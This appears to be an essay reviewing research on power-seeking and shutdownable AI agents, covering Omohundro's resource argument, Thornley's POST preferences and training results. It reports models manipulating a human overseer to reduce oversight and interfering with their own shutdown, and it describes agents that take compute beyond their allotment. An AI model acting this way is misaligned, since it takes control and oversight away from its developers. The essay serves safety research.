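In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argued that almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, such as time, energy and matter, so agents with very different goals will all tend to acquire them. We can break the argument into steps:

1. More of some resource would help the agent achieve its goal.
2. The agent recognises this and is able to get more.
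3. By its own preferences, the agent gains more from the resource than it gives up to get it.
4. The agent therefore gets more.
5. It goes on acquiring the resource beyond what its current work needs, because the surplus will be useful later.

The argument up to the fourth step requires only a local goal. An agent that cares only about fixing module A has a reason to use compute set aside for module B, if it can access it. It is more likely to do this than an agent with one exchange rate for the whole run, which would count the loss to module B against the gain.

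Thorstad's objection applies at the third step. He makes it about self-preservation, but it works equally well for acquiring resources. An agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want, and something that helps with one goal can conflict with others. To predict what the agent will do, we need to know what its goals are and how much weight each has. If those weights change between subtasks, the agent might take extra compute in one and leave it alone in another.

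The fifth step requires the agent to care about more than the current subtask. Suppose it can spend 40 minutes setting up an extra server that would save 10 minutes in every subtask. The setup would save time overall only if the agent has at least five subtasks, so an agent that cares only about its current one has no reason to do it. Local goals therefore remove much of the incentive to accumulate resources, although a single subtask that lasts for weeks could restore it.

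But an agent can care about its later subtasks without having one utility function. In the committee model, the parts may disagree about whether to spend compute on speed or on documentation, but they would all approve of acquiring more compute, since none of them loses anything by it. So short-sighted goals weaken the fifth step, but inconsistent exchange rates do little to weaken it if the agent's goals extend over the whole run.

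Turner and colleagues formalised this kind of argument by asking what is optimal under most reward functions. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that an agent's behaviour under most rearrangements of its values is weak evidence of how it will actually behave. For an agent with subtasks, developers can measure actual behaviour instead. They can offer the agent more compute than a subtask needs, with and without telling it that another subtask will follow, and see whether it stores the surplus.

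### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Shutdown raises a similar problem, since an agent that is shut down can't finish its work. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes solving this with incomplete preferences. POST stands for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. The agent has preferences between runs with the same number of steps, but none between runs of different lengths, however good or bad they are. Thornley uses "preference" in a purely behavioural sense, so an agent without a preference between two options chooses between them at random.

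He starts from theorems which imply that agents with complete preferences will rarely be neutral about shutdown. If such an agent is indifferent between a short run and a long one, any small improvement to the long run makes the agent prefer it, which gives the agent a reason to resist shutdown. Incomplete preferences avoid this because no improvement to the long run makes the agent prefer it.

Thorstad doubts that the theorems describe the dangerous cases. An agent that cares about people would take a shutdown request as a sign that continuing might do harm. Thornley's proposal is meant for agents that don't care enough about people. He calls it a third line of defence, in case developers fail to give an agent the right goals or a reliable aversion to resisting shutdown.

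One might worry that an agent without a preference about run length would toss a coin over whether to resist. Thornley answers that real choices only shift the probabilities of different lengths, and that a competent agent won't pay to shift probability between outcomes it has no preference between. In his example, an agent wants only paperclips, and resisting shutdown costs it one paperclip at the start:

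| Choice | If the run lasts one step | If the run lasts two steps | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Allow shutdown | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser compares the averages and resists shutdown. Thornley's agent compares the choices within each column and allows shutdown because that is better in both.

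His proof covers situations in which resisting leaves the agent worse off at one or more lengths and better off at none. Suppose that resisting also gave the agent a better machine, so that it would make 5 paperclips in the two-step run. Neither choice would then be better in both columns. An agent that ignored the probabilities and added up the columns would get 1 + 3 for not resisting and 0 + 5 for resisting, so it would resist. Neutrality about length removes the incentive to gain time but leaves the incentive to gain resources.

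### How the training has worked so far

To produce this pattern of choice, researchers put an agent through many rounds of the same small maze and prevent it from remembering earlier rounds. The agent collects coins, and it can press a button that delays shutdown. In round i, a coin worth c earns

reward = λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where k is the number of possible run lengths, a is how many earlier rounds had the length the agent has now chosen, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent chose the long one in the first two rounds. In the third round, the best long run earns 0.9 and the best short run earns about 1.11. Because the agent can't remember its earlier choices, it can't simply alternate, and it does best by choosing each length half the time.

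Dividing by m makes the best short run worth as much as the best long one before the adjustment for repetition. The developer deliberately removes the exchange rate between short and long runs here, whereas in the earlier example of bug fixes and manuals, rescaling rewards separately for each task removed an exchange rate that the developer wanted the agent to learn.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tried the method on simple agents in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) then tested it in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* on mazes the agents had not seen in training. With each of two standard learning algorithms, agents trained with the method collected 74% of the coins available for the length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for agents trained on coins alone. The agents trained with the method scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality,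 where 1 means an equal chance of choosing either length, while those trained on coins alone scored 0. Cullen and colleagues suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from memorising the training mazes.

They also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the mazes. In 1,000 test questions, it chose the best long run 436 times and the best short run 564 times. After ordinary training, it chose the best long run every time.

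A further test, closer to the real problem, used 100 prompts in which the language model could influence a human overseer in a way that raised its expected reward but reduced oversight. The alternative gave it more reward for any given run length and kept the oversight. After ordinary training, the model influenced the overseer 91% of the time, and the new method reduced this to 47%. Thornley's argument implies that the rate should have been close to zero. One would expect a rate of 47% if the model had learned to choose at random whenever run length was involved, which his argument was meant to rule out.

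A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports better results. When models could give something up to influence when they were shut down, the new training cut the average probability that they did so from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The share of prompts in which influencing shutdown was the most likely choice fell from more than half to almost none. Even so, an agent that interfered with its shutdown in a quarter of cases would not be safe to rely on.

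Thorstad mainly objects to how much value a neutral agent gives up. Suppose a short run can collect a coin worth 2 and a long run a coin worth 4. An ordinary agent always collects 4, while a neutral one averages 3. If the larger coin is worth 400, the neutral agent averages 201. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss. Thornley expects the loss to be smaller in practice, because a deployed agent would behave like an ordinary maximiser that was certain it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown. Such an agent could still plan ahead and do useful work. Nobody has yet tested this claim on realistic tasks.

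### Would the agent complete its preferences?

The proposal fails if the agent later acquires preferences between run lengths, as Wentworth and Lorell's contracting argument suggests it might. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid losses by making a plan and keeping to it. Some philosophers consider it irrational to let past plans decide present choices, but he points out that an engineer needs only an agent that can do so.

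This reply deals with pressure from the agent's own reasoning, but pressure from further training is harder to answer. The ordinary agents in the maze experiments scored 0 for neutrality because longer runs earned them more coins. Training a neutral agent on long jobs and rewarding only the finished work would favour a preference for longer runs in the same way. The developer would have to keep the special reward throughout training or repeat the neutrality tests after every stage.

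Thornley also takes up a suggestion by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues that developers could use the same structure for contexts, with preferences within each context and none between them. An agent with subtasks would then have no incentive to seek out one over another, but it would also have no basis for dividing a shared budget between them, so someone else would have to do that.

### Putting the shutdown instruction first

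Benavoli and colleagues also argue for incomplete preferences, but in the human rather than the machine. Developers often train a model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and a person who can't compare two answers still has to pick one. She may pick differently next time, which looks irrational to a system designed on the assumption that she can rank everything. In their model, a machine always defers to a fully rational person, but it may not defer to an imperfectly rational one unless it represents its uncertainty about what she wants. Forcing people to choose could therefore make a machine less likely to let them overrule it.

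One proposal for shutdown is to give the agent lexicographic utilities, which work like alphabetical order. The agent compares its options first by whether they obey the shutdown instruction and considers the task only to break ties, so no task can outweigh obedience. An ordinary weighted sum can't guarantee this. If obedience is worth 100 points, a task worth 150 outweighs it, and giving obedience more points only raises the task value needed to outweigh it. The agent's preference must also depend on context, since it should prefer stopping when the person says "shut down" and running when she says the opposite.

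Because the rule gives up continuity, it is hard to apply under uncertainty. Two actions rarely have exactly the same probability of obeying a future instruction, so an agent that followed the rule strictly might never consider its task and could spend its whole budget checking for a shutdown message. A developer could tell it to ignore differences below 1%, but over many steps these small differences could add up to a large loss of obedience. The developer also has to define disobedience. Thornley points out that whether an action counts as resisting shutdown depends on what people want, because an agent might legitimately avoid an early shutdown by doing good work.

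### Training agents to be more consistent

Developers could instead try to reduce the inconsistency. Andrews proposes to generate artificial choice problems, collect a model's answers, and penalise it during training for violating the axioms of rational choice. For purchases, the penalty would be 1 − CCEI, which is zero when the choices are consistent. The method needs no human labels, because it checks the model's answers only against one another. Andrews would also word the same problem in several ways and count conflicting answers as violations. A second model could search for problems likely to expose violations.

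Andrews would calculate the penalty within one role and one context at a time. If each of the coding agent's modules formed its own batch, the agent would receive no penalty, because its choices conflict only across modules. For the method to work, the developer would have to put both modules in one batch with a common budget. One of the contexts Andrews suggests, dividing time across tasks, would combine tasks in this way.

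The paper proposes a method but reports no experiments. It cites several studies in which training made models' probabilities more coherent, including one where training on forecasting results reduced contradictions without targeting them. Preferences have no outcomes to check against, so they may not improve in the same way. A model could also get a zero penalty by splitting every artificial budget evenly while still treating its real subtasks inconsistently. The method could undo Thornley's method, because an agent that chooses run lengths at random may look inconsistent. A developer who wanted to use both would have to leave run length out of the choice problems.

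Consistent preferences help developers mainly by letting them predict more from fewer tests. Suppose an agent does 20 kinds of subtask, and a developer inspects three of them at random. If the agent undervalues the user's data in only one kind, the developer has a 15% chance of inspecting that kind. If the agent undervalues the data equally in all 20, any inspection can reveal the fault, and the developer may be able to fix it everywhere with one correction.

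The danger is that a fault nobody recognises would also affect all 20. Andrews stresses that a perfectly coherent model could have terrible aims, and that the penalties can't replace other ways of judging behaviour. Consistent long-run goals would also restore the fifth step of the resource argument. The benefit seems to outweigh the danger for the rates at which an agent spends one user's money, time and compute within a job, because the user can say what those rates should be. The case for training an agent to hold consistent preferences about the state of the world in general is much weaker, because nobody has a reliable answer to check them against.

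### One price for a shared resource

A developer can often get consistent compute use more simply, by stating how much compute a result is worth. In the two-module example, suppose the developer states in the instructions for both modules that a fix is worth at most 10 units of compute. The agent then leaves the 30-unit bug in A and fixes all six bugs in B that need 10 units or less. It uses the same 35 units as before but fixes six bugs instead of two.

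Any limit per fix between 6 and 30 units would give this result. A limit on the total would not be enough by itself. If the agent had 35 units for the whole run and began with module A, it could use 30 of them there, leaving only 5 for module B.

The exchange rate between compute and fixes still has to be roughly right. At 4 units per fix, the agent would repair nothing. At 40, it would also repair the 35-unit bug it originally left in module A, and the whole job would take 100 units. The agent must then apply the rate in practice. Exchange rates can shift even when a model has explicit priorities, so developers should measure how much compute the agent uses in each subtask. The rate must also apply to compute from every source, or the agent will have a reason to look for compute it doesn't have to count.

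A limit on compute can't settle a conflict between the subtasks' goals. Suppose one subtask is to make a program secure and another is to make it fast. The first adds a safety check that slows the program down, and the second removes it. Each change takes 2 units of compute, well within the limit of 10, so both subtasks can justify their work. If they take turns, they will use 4 units per round and leave the program as it was. Lowering the limit below 2 would end the cycle, but it would also prevent both kinds of work.

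To resolve the conflict, the agent needs a rule for how much speed to give up for security. The user might say that a check should stay unless it slows the program by more than 5%, or that security always comes first. A developer can't work out that rule from the cost of compute, and two copies can't discover it if each is given only its own goal.
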